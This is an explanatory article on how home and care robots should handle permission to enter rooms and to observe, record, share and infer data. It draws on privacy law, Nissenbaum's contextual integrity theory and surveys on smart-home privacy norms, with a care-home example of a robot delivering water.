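# How household and care robots should infer permission to enter, observe and record

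## What does a household or care robot need permission to do?

Household and care robots do chores such as vacuuming, carrying laundry and bringing people drinks in the places where people live. They must sense their surroundings to move safely, and many send the resulting data to computers elsewhere. A human cleaner or nurse learns when to knock, when to look away and what not to repeat, mostly without being told, but a robot may not have learned any of this. The people who build and run these robots therefore have to decide what a robot may do in a bedroom or a bathroom, which depends on who is there, what they are doing and who will get the data.

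Most home robots are still single-purpose machines such as robot vacuums. Companies sold about 20.1 million consumer service robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). Robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of that total, while 536 robots were for care at home.

Humanoid robots, which have arms and hands for general housework, are only beginning to reach homes. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, was due in American homes at the end of 2026 for $20,000 or $499 a month. Human operators were to control it at first. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on a humanoid cleaning service. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready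 to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expected wider adoption to take years.

Care homes and hospitals have mostly tried plainer machines. Graf's *Service robots at residential care facilities* describes the work of Fraunhofer IPA, a German engineering institute. One project robot, CASERO 3, is a driverless cart that fetches laundry containers and can also patrol at night, alerting staff if it finds a resident wandering. Humanoid companions for older people may follow soon. Yap's *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces* (2026) reported in November that experts expect lifelike machines to expose children and older people in particular to privacy risks and emotional attachment.

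### Five acts that need separate permission

Letting a robot into the house can involve permission for entry, observation, recording, sharing and inference, and someone can reasonably agree to one of these while refusing another.

Entry, or coming into a space, can intrude even when the robot keeps no data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet... but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, brought 36 people from 15 American households into a laboratory that resembled a living room to design privacy features around a real robot steered by a researcher. One participant recalled watching films the night before and wanting to be alone, and found even the robot's presence in the same space "kind of weird", a complaint that no data setting would address.

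Observation means sensing what happens in a space, which a robot can do without entering it. Almost all the households wanted to restrict where or when the robot could go. But a robot that stays out of the bedroom can still listen from the hallway, and Li and colleagues note that the households' restrictions did not cover this.

Recording means keeping data about what the robot sensed. A robot that uses a camera image to avoid a chair and then discards the image has observed the room without recording it. This matters because people count on others to forget. One mother in the same study said that a friend who overhears something might forget it but the robot would not, although the household could at least delete the robot's data.

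Sharing means passing data to someone else, such as the manufacturer, a remote operator, a relative or another person in the house. Li and colleagues gave their participants a scenario in which a woman named Anna is dictating tomorrow's tasks while the robot rolls down the hallway to collect the rubbish. She calls out to it, asking for a 7 a.m. reminder to order balloons for Emma's surprise party. The robot has permission to be in the hallway, hear Anna and store the reminder, but reading it aloud at breakfast would reveal the party to Emma. Sharing also happens out of sight. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, describes privacy-sensitive data flowing between fleets of robots and the large AI models that those fleets have in common.

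Inference means working out something new from data the robot already holds. An earlier Fraunhofer robot, Care-O-bot 3, connected to a database of care-home residents, recognised each person and offered a drink to those who had not drunk enough. Concluding that someone is short of fluids is a judgement about health. A resident who is happy for the robot to see their face in a common room might still object to that judgement, or to who hears about it.

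These differences matter in a current legal dispute. Pal (2026), in *Those cute delivery robots could be the new Flock surveillance menace*, reported in October on lawsuits against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, whose machines deliver food on city streets. The suits allege that the robots measured faces and hands without consent. According to Neely (2026), in *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras*, the plaintiffs, two Chicago residents, also allege that the companies linked the data to names and addresses and trained AI systems on it. The companies deny the claims and describe their data as navigational. Delivery robots need cameras to navigate pavements, so the court has to determine whether the companies did anything else with the images.

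### Does permission to enter include permission to record?

In *Robots in the Home* (2015), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski asked whether a robot's permission to be in a space also lets it record there. She found that American courts had ruled both ways in comparable cases involving people.

Several court decisions separate permission to be present from permission to record or use special senses. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police had brought a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch. The Supreme Court accepted that visitors, including police, have an implicit licence to walk up and knock, but held that this licence did not cover bringing the dog. Kaminski takes this to suggest that a robot with a licence to be in a room may still lack one to record or use unusual senses there. In California's *Shulman* case (1998), a car-crash victim knew that a nurse would hear and remember their conversation,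 but in Kaminski's account, recording it still violated the victim's privacy. In *Dietemann* (1971), reporters posing as patients had entered a quack doctor's home office. A federal appeals court sided with the doctor, although the reporters were not technically trespassing.

In *Desnick* (1995), reporters again posed as patients and recorded, this time at an eye doctor's office, but another appeals court found no violation. Kaminski suggests that such cases may depend on whether the recording happens in a home, since the *Desnick* court itself treated recording without permission at home as the greater risk to privacy. That would explain why the two courts ruled differently on the reporters. It would not explain the case of the crash victim, who was not at home, so location is probably only part of the answer.

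Courts have also treated some observation from outside as if it were entry. In *Kyllo* (2001), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before using a thermal imager to learn about the inside of a house. But the ruling covered technology "not in general public use", and the Court had earlier allowed police to look down from aircraft without a warrant, partly because aircraft are common. Kaminski warns that this reasoning could weaken the protection if robots become equally common, although the Court has also stressed preserving the privacy people had before new technology.

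The argument is harder when the owner never said no. A robot has to sense a room to cross it, which could be a reason to protect the data, just as a phone call is protected even though it has to travel over the telephone company's lines. But one could also argue that anybody who buys a machine known to move around and record has accepted the risk. Kaminski leaves the matter open. The second argument looks weak for everyone except the buyer, because a visitor, a child or a roommate accepted nothing. Even the buyer may have had only the vacuuming in mind.

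Under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the state, courts have often held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a company, so police can obtain it without a warrant. Some judges were already doubting that rule for digital records when Kaminski wrote. In disputes between private parties, however, giving information to a company can oblige the company to protect it. A family that lets its robot send floor plans to the manufacturer may therefore be unknowingly weakening its privacy protection against the police.

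### How a moving robot differs from a camera on the wall

People can learn a fixed camera's field of view, then sit behind the camera or undress somewhere else. A mobile robot's software sets a new viewpoint every few seconds. *Robot-Sized Gaps in Surveillance Law* distinguishes robots from laptops on this basis, because robots "proactively explore the physical world". Kaminski describes how this disturbs the ways people manage how accessible they are, which rely on walls, trusted relationships and fading memories. A robot can pass a wall or sense through it, its friendly manner may win trust that the company behind it hasn't earned, and the data it stores does not fade.

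Many robots also use their cameras to steer, so switching the camera off would make them a hazard in a crowded bedroom. But steering doesn't require detailed images. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier system that navigates using images of 16 by 16 pixels, far smaller than the 384-by-384 images used for comparison. Software turns each small image into a map of labelled regions, such as floor or chair, which the robot uses to navigate.

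In the first of two surveys, 66% of 62 respondents would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and respondents preferred a camera that captures little detail to software that blurs a sharp picture afterwards. In the second survey, of 149 people, respondents most often judged that an image of 32 by 32 pixels no longer contained private information when the robot was more than three metres from a face or a passport. When it was within half a metre, they wanted 16 by 16 or 8 by 8. Such coarse images can make the robot navigate worse. The respondents were also about 27 on average, and few people that age have needed help with washing. Still, the surveys undercut any claim that a robot that needs a camera must see everything.

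A robot that talks can pass information between people in the same home, unlike a camera that only sends pictures to an outside monitor. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues worried that one household member could access another's conversations with the robot. They usually suggested a separate profile for each user, and most thought the robot should tell users apart by voice, face or some other bodily feature. Limiting what the robot shares in this way would mean letting it observe and record more. One participant added that recognising the user is useless unless the robot also recognises "the person right next to you".

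People don't necessarily feel more watched by a robot than by a camera. In the interview study *Is it always watching?* (2025), only a few participants thought a social robot's mobility would make other privacy risks worse. Caine, Šabanović and Carter expected a moving robot to make people hide more, but found the reverse in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home* (2012). They asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to prepare a surprise party for a caregiver who was supposedly monitoring them through a wall camera, a stationary robot or a robot that followed them around. Four of the six people with the wall camera tried to hide what they were doing, for instance by holding flowers behind their backs. Only one of the six people with the stationary robot did so, and only one of the six with the moving robot.

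With only six people in each group, the evidence is weak, and the difference between the camera and the two robots combined narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057). The interviews did not explain the difference, since participants had a fair idea of what the robots could see. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to take more care with robots, because not thinking to hide from one does not amount to consent.

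Mobility can help, too. Caine and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be having sex with a partner in a home with a wall camera or a moving robot. Comfort fell by about five points with the camera but only half a point with the robot, possibly, they suggest, because a person can send a robot out of the room. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) discusses a related idea, home robots that turn their sensors away, which a camera bolted to the ceiling can't do.

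### Three ways to give permission

Rule-based permission is permission that someone sets in advance with an explicit rule, such as "no camera while someone is bathing". A learned norm is a standard of acceptable conduct that the robot infers from data, general knowledge or the household's behaviour. Explicit consent is a person's informed, voluntary and revocable agreement to a specific act.

Untrained people suggest all of these methods. The households that Li and colleagues studied proposed rules about forbidden rooms and active hours. They also wanted the robot to learn their routines, and one man allowed it "maybe a month or so" to pick up the cues. They wanted it to ask before entering certain areas. An eleven-year-old girl combined a rule with consent when she suggested that the robot should be unable to look at screens unless someone told it to.

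### The standing case: a glass of water

Suppose a robot that steers by camera is bringing water to a care home resident who asked for it. The door to the resident's two-person room is ajar, and a care worker is washing the roommate behind a curtain.

Care-O-bot 3 has already offered drinks to care-home residents. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robotic service assistant serves drinks to residents* describes a successor, stocked with up to 28 drinks or snacks, that served residents in the common room of a Mannheim home for a week. Permission becomes a harder question when a robot runs the same errand in a shared bedroom.

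The resident's request is almost certainly an invitation to her bedside, but it comes from her alone. Her roommate, who also lives there, and the care worker are bystanders in this encounter, meaning people whom the robot affects but who did not choose it. The open door is weak evidence of permission, since the care worker may have forgotten to close it or left it open to hear the corridor.

The robot starts observing before it reaches the doorway. From the corridor, its camera might see through a gap in the curtain. If it takes spoken requests, its microphones will also pick up what the care worker and the roommate say to each other, because the curtain doesn't block sound. The robot needs each image only for a moment to get around the furniture. Keeping the images, perhaps so that engineers can study a near-collision, would be recording, and neither woman permits that by wanting water or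 a wash.

If the robot gets stuck behind a wheelchair and a remote operator takes over, the operator sees the room. Or suppose the resident's son, waiting outside, asks why the water is late, and the robot answers that staff are washing the other woman. The reply is polite and truthful, but the robot has told a stranger something about her body. Even from a log without pictures, the robot's software could infer that she cannot wash without help if the curtain is closed and a care worker is present at ten every morning.

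Turning back at the door would avoid most of this but leave the resident without her water. Graf stresses that older people in care homes need to drink regularly to avoid dehydration, and that staff often lack the time to offer drinks. The robot could also wait, speak from the doorway, lower its camera's resolution or ask the care worker to take the glass, though speaking would interrupt the wash.

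## What makes an act acceptable in one setting and not in another?

A care worker who tells the nurse on duty that a resident has a sore on her back is doing her job. If she tells another resident's son the same thing in the corridor, she betrays the resident. The sore is a private matter in both cases, so its privacy can't explain why only one of these acts is acceptable.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) sets out a theory of why an act can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. She first addressed surveillance in public. According to Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, she started from three principles in American law, which restrained government agents, restricted access to sensitive records and protected private spaces. People objected when a shop tracked its customers through loyalty cards, even though none of these principles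 covered the practice. Nissenbaum explained such objections by arguing that every part of life has norms about information, including the parts that happen in public.

Contextual integrity is the theory that privacy is intact when information flows in line with the norms of the setting it comes from. The 2004 article divided these into norms of appropriateness, which cover what information fits a setting, and norms of distribution, which cover how it may be passed on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example that it is appropriate for patients to discuss their physical condition with a doctor, but not their salary.

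On this view, privacy is a right to live in a world that mostly meets our expectations about where information goes, rather than a right to secrecy or control (Nissenbaum, *Privacy in Context*, 2009, excerpted by Internet2). Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) rejects any presumption in favour of withholding information. This suits a care home, where staff need to know about residents to look after them. If every shift handover counted as a loss of privacy, good care would always look like a privacy violation that needed justifying.

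### Five parts of an information flow

Nissenbaum describes a flow of information using five things: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). Consent is the familiar condition, but information can also move in confidence, reciprocally, because someone needs it or because the law requires it.

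She argues that street cameras lack reciprocity, because you can see a passer-by looking at you but can't see who is watching through a camera. This is her answer to people who defend the cameras on the ground that any passer-by could see the same thing. In the same way, you can see a care worker who glances round a curtain, but not a remote operator who looks through a robot.

A description of an information flow is ambiguous if it leaves out any of the five parameters in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, "the robot shares health data" could describe a nurse receiving an alert or an insurer buying a file. Surveys that Nissenbaum ran with Kirsten Martin suggest that people fill in such gaps differently.

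Nissenbaum's approach deliberately treats consent as only one condition among many. In 2011 she argued that websites should face substantive limits based on each setting, instead of relying on notice and consent. In a care home, a nurse can read a resident's chart without asking for consent each time, while a consent form signed at admission would not make it acceptable to sell footage of the bathroom.

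Nissenbaum defines a context by its roles, activities, norms and purposes rather than by its location, even if a context such as health care usually happens in a hospital. A robot therefore can't identify the context just from its position on a map. The norms of personal care apply around a bed while a care worker washes someone there, but different norms apply half an hour later when a friend sits in the same place to gossip.

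### Testing a practice that breaks the old norms

The Internet2 extracts include a nine-step procedure for judging a new practice. An evaluator describes how information flows, identifies the setting, the people and the transmission principles, and compares them with the norms people already live by. If the practice changes the actors, the information or the transmission principle, it is a prima facie violation. The evaluator then considers harm, freedom, power and fairness, asks how the practice affects the purposes of the setting, and recommends for or against it.

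Comparing new practices with existing norms would, on its own, count against every useful novelty, and Nissenbaum calls the comparison "inherently conservative". She favors existing norms by default because she sees them as a settled compromise among many interests. Anyone who can show that the new practice is morally better can overturn that presumption.

Nissenbaum considers the purposes of a setting as well as who gains and who loses. Employers would like to see job applicants' health records, and someone who only weighed interests might find a case for letting them. She points out that patients who fear leaks lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own and other people's health and so works against the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can go against the patient. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, and she accepts this exception to confidentiality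 because it serves the purposes of health care.

Suppose a care home wants a robot to look into each bedroom at night, as a night nurse used to do, and send an image to a control desk. The sender has changed and the recipient may have too, so the practice is a prima facie violation. The home could defend it with evidence that the robot finds fallen residents sooner or wakes fewer people. But a care home is meant to be a place to live as well as to look after people's health, and hourly inspection does nothing to make it a better place to live.

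Nissenbaum concedes that purposes are often the most disputed part of a context. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) reported progress in explaining how a context's purpose makes its norms legitimate, but wanted more work on how contexts form and what determines their purposes. Until someone does that work, the home's managers, residents and regulators have to debate how much disturbance a gain in safety justifies.

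### One norm in logical form

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, puts part of the theory into formal logic. In Radics's outline of the model, agents hold roles and send each other messages, and each message adds to what its recipient knows. A sequence of these steps is called a trace, and the norms determine which traces respect privacy.

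Positive norms permit a transfer. American health privacy rules, for instance, let a hospital disclose health information for treatment. Negative norms restrict transfers, as when the same rules require a patient's authorisation, with some exceptions, before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the two kinds combine. A transfer is acceptable if it satisfies at least one applicable positive norm (P) and every applicable negative norm (N):

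(P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ … ∧ Nₘ)

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

Norms can also refer to the past and the future. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, reproduces a rule for banks: a bank that sends a customer's information to a third party must previously have sent the customer a notice, or must eventually send one. An invented norm for a care-home robot could look like this:

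```
IF    send(robot, recipient, care-information about resident)
THEN  ( inrole(recipient, nurse-of-resident) AND purpose(care)
        OR PREVIOUSLY consents(resident, this-transfer) )
AND   ( NOT image-of-washing
        OR PREVIOUSLY consents(resident, this-transfer) )
AND   ( PREVIOUSLY send(home, resident, notice)
        OR EVENTUALLY send(home, resident, notice) )
```

The lines after THEN contain two positive norms, one for nurses and one for anyone the resident has agreed to. The lines after each AND on the left are negative norms. If the home gives notice, the robot may tell the nurse in words that the resident needs help, but it may not send her a picture of the wash unless the resident has agreed. The robot may not share anything with a visitor without the resident's agreement, because no other positive norm covers visitors.

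Writing the norm out formally exposes gaps that are easy to miss in English. Under the current version, consent that a resident gave in March still counts in May even if she withdrew it in April. The norm needs a further condition that she has not since withdrawn consent, much as American banking rules require that a customer has not opted out.

A promise to give notice later is harder to repair. Datta and colleagues call an action "weakly compliant" if it meets the present requirements, even if it creates a future duty that nobody can fulfil. A robot could send its report today by promising to notify the resident later, even though the resident's dementia is advancing and they will never understand the notice. "Strong compliance" rules this out by requiring that at least one possible future satisfies the whole policy.

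The logic cannot determine the purpose of an act. Datta and colleagues allow a statement to be true, false or unknown, and they leave a human expert to decide whether a message was sent for treatment. Software that checks such rules cannot determine purpose either. A robot can look up which nurses are on the rota, but it cannot tell from the rota why a nurse wants the information.

### The glass of water, one change at a time

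In our running example, a robot bringing water to one resident finds a care worker washing her roommate. Suppose the robot tells the nurse on duty that the water will be late because of the wash, and immediately deletes its images. The table lists the five parts of this flow of information and a change to try in each.

| Part of the flow | Starting value | Changed value |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The roommate | The resident who asked for water |
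| Sender | The robot | A remote operator |
| Recipient | The nurse on duty | The roommate's daughter |
| Type of information | That a wash is under way | An image of the wash |
| Transmission principle | Live sensing, nothing kept | Storage for 30 days |

A human assistant carrying the glass would have told the nurse the same thing, so the robot's initial report to the nurse fits existing norms if the robot counts as an assistant. Nissenbaum describes senders by their roles, so if the robot counts as a manufacturer's equipment instead, the sender is new and the flow of information is already suspect. It seems fair to call the robot an assistant only while the information stays inside the home.

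If the robot instead tells the roommate's daughter that her mother is having a wash, the act goes from acceptable to doubtful. A nurse's role gives her a reason to know this, but a daughter's role settles very little, because some mothers want their daughters to hear everything and others would be mortified. The act becomes acceptable again only with a second change, such as the mother's consent. Even if the daughter is a proxy, meaning someone entitled to decide for a person who lacks capacity, she needs only the facts that bear on her decisions, and the wash probably isn't one of them.

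If the nurse is still the recipient but the robot stores what it senses for 30 days, only the transmission principle has changed. The flow now departs from existing norms, because a care assistant's glance leaves no recording that other people can replay. The home would have to show that storage serves the residents' care. It might be able to justify keeping the minute before a fall, when nobody knows whether the resident hit her head. Keeping recordings of every errand in case an engineer finds them useful serves the manufacturer rather than the home's purpose of caring for residents.

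The theory does not fit storage well, because data stored on a robot is not flowing to anyone, and the worry is mostly about what somebody will do with it later. Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter covering how data is used. In 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even where rules restrict transfers between the two.

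The other changes are quicker to judge. Telling the nurse that the first resident is still waiting for her water is harmless, since the resident asked for it. An image of the wash shows the nurse far more than is needed to explain a delay. If a remote operator sends the message, the operator has already seen into the room, and that earlier flow of information needs its own justification.

The type of information can also change after the robot has collected it. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for raw data are good enough for what people infer from it. She finds that the hardest cases are signals such as motion-detector readings and bare coordinates, which seem meaningless and so fall outside norms about health or family life. A log of the robot's stops also seems meaningless until someone connects it with the roommate's washes.

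### Is an unannounced entry an information flow?

Suppose a robot has no camera or microphone, finds its way by bumping gently into things, and keeps no data. If it pushes through the curtain while a care worker is washing a resident's roommate, nobody learns anything about the roommate, but she still seems to have been wronged. Nissenbaum defines a violation of contextual integrity as a breach of informational norms, so her definition doesn't cover this wrong.

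A defender of the theory can reply that entry is nearly always a flow of information. Most robots have to sense a room to cross it, and anyone who walks in learns who is there and in what state. "After knocking and hearing an answer" then works as a transmission principle, as "in confidence" does. A knock gives the person inside time to pull up a blanket or put away a letter, and so to decide what the visitor learns. The reply also explains why a nurse may come in during a wash when a visitor may not. It partly explains why the bumping robot is offensive too, since the roommate can't tell by looking that it has no camera.

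The reply fails when a robot adds its presence but no new information. Suppose the roommate has agreed to a sensor that already shows the nurse everything a robot at the bedside could pick up. If entry were only a flow of information, sending the robot in as well would give the roommate nothing new to complain about, yet she now has a machine next to her bed. The participant in the living-room study by Li and colleagues who wanted to be alone had a similar complaint, which was not about data.

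Broader definitions of privacy cover such cases. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison, quoted in Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defined privacy as a limit on others' access to a person "through information, attention, or physical proximity". These three kinds of access correspond to recording, observation and entry. *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, by Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues, reports a taxonomy that adds three kinds of privacy to the informational kind: physical privacy over one's space, psychological privacy over one's thoughts and values, and social privacy over interactions with others and their influence.

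Philosophers also speak of decisional privacy, which is freedom from interference in personal choices. A robot would threaten it by returning to a resident's bedside every ten minutes until she drank her water. She might not mind the robot knowing how much she drinks but still resent the pressure.

These definitions also have problems. If privacy is limited access, a nurse reduces a resident's privacy even by coming when called. Moore, whom Rueben and colleagues also cite, avoids this problem by defining privacy as control over access, since a resident who calls the nurse is exercising control. But by that definition, a resident who can't control who comes in because of dementia seems to have no privacy, even if staff are careful to knock. Norms handle this case better because visitors must follow them whether or not the resident can enforce them.

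It is probably best to keep Nissenbaum's method and extend it to norms that aren't about information. Nissenbaum (2007) did not propose contextual integrity as a full definition of privacy, and she treats informational norms as only some of a context's norms. Knocking before entering, for example, is a norm of care homes with its own roles, purpose and exceptions for emergencies. An evaluator can therefore ask who is entering, who is inside, what they are doing, on what condition the entry happens and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

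Elizabeth O'Neill has proposed a much larger extension, using contextual integrity to evaluate technological change in general. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) says this may be a useful addition but may not uncover every morally relevant effect. Extending the theory to entry is safer because people have long had norms about bedroom doors. In the standing case, the robot should therefore wait for the person behind the curtain to answer before entering, even with its camera off.

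### When the norms are disputed, unjust or missing

Everything so far depends on an evaluator being able to find the norm that prevails in a setting. In her book, Nissenbaum compared web searches with library visits and concluded that search companies should keep queries as confidential as librarians keep borrowing records. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Patriot Act gave the American government access to library records. An evaluator who took that access as the prevailing norm could have used the same method to justify state access to searches. An evaluator who compared the web with newspapers or television would have judged search companies less strictly.

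Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, imagines a neutral judge trying to apply contextual integrity in court. Google's critics describe its users as researchers, and Google would probably describe them as consumers. The judge can't use the theory to decide whose description to adopt or how to rank the values at stake, so Diamantis expects the richer and more persistent side to win in the long run. The same dispute could arise in a care home if the operator called a bedroom a ward, where staff routinely watch patients, and the resident called it her home.

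According to Prégent, Nissenbaum has conceded that evaluators sometimes cannot find the relevant norms, but she argues that rival theories do no better in those cases. She may be right, but that is little help to whoever has to program the robot. The difficulty of finding norms is a weaker objection in a care home than on the web, because professional duties already settle many questions about who may enter and observe.

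Settled norms can still be bad. If staff in a home have always walked in without knocking, a robot that does the same breaks no norm. Prégent cites Lisa Austin's worry that once a society is used to public surveillance, the theory can no longer explain what is wrong with it. Diamantis adds that companies can exploit this process, because a data practice that survives its first challenges eventually becomes part of the background against which judges assess the next one. If robots stored bedroom video for five years without a complaint, storing it could become the norm.

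Nissenbaum accepts that critics may call her trust in old norms naive, because powerful people entrench the practices that suit them. She hopes the moral part of the evaluation will expose such cases. Prégent objects that the moral part may never begin, since it starts only after someone has flagged a departure from the norm. This is a real flaw in the book's procedure. Nissenbaum's 2019 article offers a solution by allowing an evaluator to map the information flows and then assess interests, values and purposes directly, without needing an older practice for comparison. A care home that applies the theory should do this every time, and should evaluate its staff's habits in the same way as the robot's.

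The robot should also check whom a norm suits. Diamantis cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. For example, leaving a door ajar may suit adults who can get up and close it, but not people who can't.

There may be no norms for new machines. Prégent defines a socially disruptive technology as one that severely changes the norms and values of its own setting. She argues that contextual integrity can judge such a technology only in retrospect, once new norms have settled. She also does not think evaluators can borrow norms from a similar setting, because in Nissenbaum's theory a norm gets its authority from the particular setting that shaped it.

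The robot with the water is probably not disruptive in this sense. Prégent sees no difficulty in judging virtual assistants for doctors by the existing norms of health care, and carrying water to bedsides is a long-established practice. A talking companion that lives with a family and remembers every conversation is more likely to be disruptive.

But even the water robot can do things no assistant did, such as letting a stranger in another city look through its camera or sharing what it learned in one bedroom with a whole fleet. No custom covers these functions, so Prégent's objection fully applies to them. An evaluator can still ask whether they help care for the residents, but two evaluators who disagree have no older practice to guide them. A careful builder would leave such functions switched off until the residents and staff have given their views.

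## What do people accept from machines in their homes?

To apply contextual integrity to a robot, a builder has to know which norms people hold. Surveys are the obvious way to find out, and three on smart-home devices have together collected more than 400,000 ratings. There is much less evidence on robots, and hardly any of it comes from people who need care.

### How a vignette survey varies the five parameters

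A vignette survey asks people to rate versions of a short scenario that differ by one detail at a time. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues generated their scenarios from Nissenbaum's five parameters. They varied the sender (a household device), the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, and kept the device's owner as the subject. For example, a sleep monitor might send audio of its owner to the manufacturer if the owner has consented. After they dropped implausible combinations, such as a refrigerator that reports its owner's heart rate, 3,840 scenarios remained.

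That was too many for one person to rate, so the researchers split them into 48 sets, each about one device and one type of information. Each participant rated 82 flows from one set on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The survey cost $2,800, took less than six hours and produced usable answers from 1,731 American adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

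Most information flows scored below zero for acceptability. The owner's consent was the only condition with a positive average for every recipient, from 0.58 to 1.38. In an emergency, flows were acceptable to all of the six recipients tested with this condition except government intelligence agencies. Advertising (−1.51 to −1.24) and indefinite storage (−1.53 to −0.87) scored lowest. Even when a privacy policy permitted the flow, the average was negative for all recipients but one.

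Because respondents read that the owner had already agreed, the high score for consent shows that they respect an owner's choice, but not how readily they would make the same choice themselves. One respondent also pointed out that a customer can "consent" by ticking a box under a policy they have never read.

### Who receives the data, and what for

In the same survey, average scores ranged from −1.53 to 1.38 across recipients and conditions, but only from −0.87 to −0.23 across devices and types of information. Part of this difference may come from the survey's design. Participants saw recipients and conditions side by side, which encourages people to distinguish between them, but each participant saw only one device and one type of information.

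Three years later, Abdi, Zhan and colleagues ran a survey less open to this objection, reported in *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*. They asked 1,738 people, about half of them users of voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, to rate flows of information from the assistant. Each participant judged six types of information and a range of recipients. The recipient still had the most influence on the ratings. The type of information came second when the recipient was a person, but the conditions on the flow came second when it was a company or the police.

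Based on the regression coefficients that Abdi and colleagues report, the odds of an "acceptable" rating were about 26 times higher for a partner than for visitors in general, and about three times higher for a housekeeper. The odds were no higher for neighbours than for visitors. Stating a purpose raised the odds by roughly 50%.

When the recipient was a company, acceptance depended on whether it needed the information. Respondents would let an app that reads emails aloud access their email, but not a music app. Across all the types of information, the odds of acceptance were about five times higher for an app whose function matched the data. Apthorpe and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect for devices. People minded a report on their eating habits less when it came from the refrigerator. This standard is hard to apply to a general-purpose robot, because almost any data could be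 relevant to something it does. Its makers would probably have to justify each flow of data by the robot's current task, such as carrying water, rather than by its overall purpose.

The two surveys had different results for anonymity. Apthorpe and colleagues found that a promise of anonymity rarely made a significant difference, while Abdi and colleagues found that it helped nearly as much as letting users review and delete their data. Apthorpe's earlier survey had only about 37 people per question and used a very strict threshold for significance, so it could have missed moderate effects. It could also have missed a moderate effect from promising not to store the data, which seldom helped in its results.

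Both surveys were only about the person who owns or uses the device. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 761 Americans about data on bystanders. Each participant imagined being a device's owner or a bystander in one of four situations: sharing a rented home, staying overnight with a friend, renting through Airbnb, or doing domestic work. The device was a camera, a speaker or a door lock in a common room. The table shows how some changes affected the odds of a more favourable rating.

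| Change in the scenario | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| **Recipient, compared with the device's owner** | |
| The manufacturer's employees or a government body | −59% |
| Another company's employees | −77% |
| The owner's friends, family or neighbours | −82% |
| **Purpose, compared with the safety of people in the home** | |
| Investigating a crime | +77% |
| Troubleshooting the device | −50% |
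| Enforcing house rules | −68% |
| Sharing a memory | −75% |
| Monitoring work | −82% |
| **Type of data, compared with audio** | |
| A log of how the person used the device | +19% |
| Video | No significant difference |

The owner's friends and family are the least acceptable recipients here, although the owner's immediate family was among the most acceptable in the 2018 survey. The categories don't match exactly, but the most likely explanation is that the data here are about someone other than the owner. People don't mind their own family knowing when they sleep, but a cleaner has no reason to want her employer's family to know what she said in the kitchen. Frik and colleagues cite a study by Musale and Lee in which ratings were similar whether the data concerned the owner or another occupant. However, all of its participants took the role of the owner, so the study didn't measure what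 other occupants would accept.

Acceptance also depends on the combination of who receives the data and why. People generally disliked sending data to a government body but accepted it for investigating a crime, and they were more accepting of company employees who were fixing the device. In the standing case, people might accept an engineer looking at images of the robot's near-collision if the engineer used them only for repairs. If the care home's manager used the same images to time how long the care worker spent on the wash, the purpose would be monitoring work, which had the lowest odds of acceptance in the table.

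### When the machine can move

None of these surveys covered entry, because devices such as door locks and speakers stay where people put them. In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) described twelve imaginary home assistants to 90 people from Europe, Africa and the Americas. The assistants differed in how they moved (not at all, along a set path, around one floor, or everywhere) and in what they could do (only watch, turn to look around, or also handle objects). After each description, participants rated their privacy concern from 0 to 100.

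Concern rose with each step up in movement and in ability. Movement had the larger effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.23 against 0.06 for ability. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. People's comments suggest they worried about losing control. They could put a stationary device in the kitchen and keep a path-bound one out of the bedroom, and some thought they could escape a single-floor robot by going upstairs. One participant wrote that with a robot that could climb stairs, "there is no safe place in the house". A robot with hands could also open doors and search through belongings.

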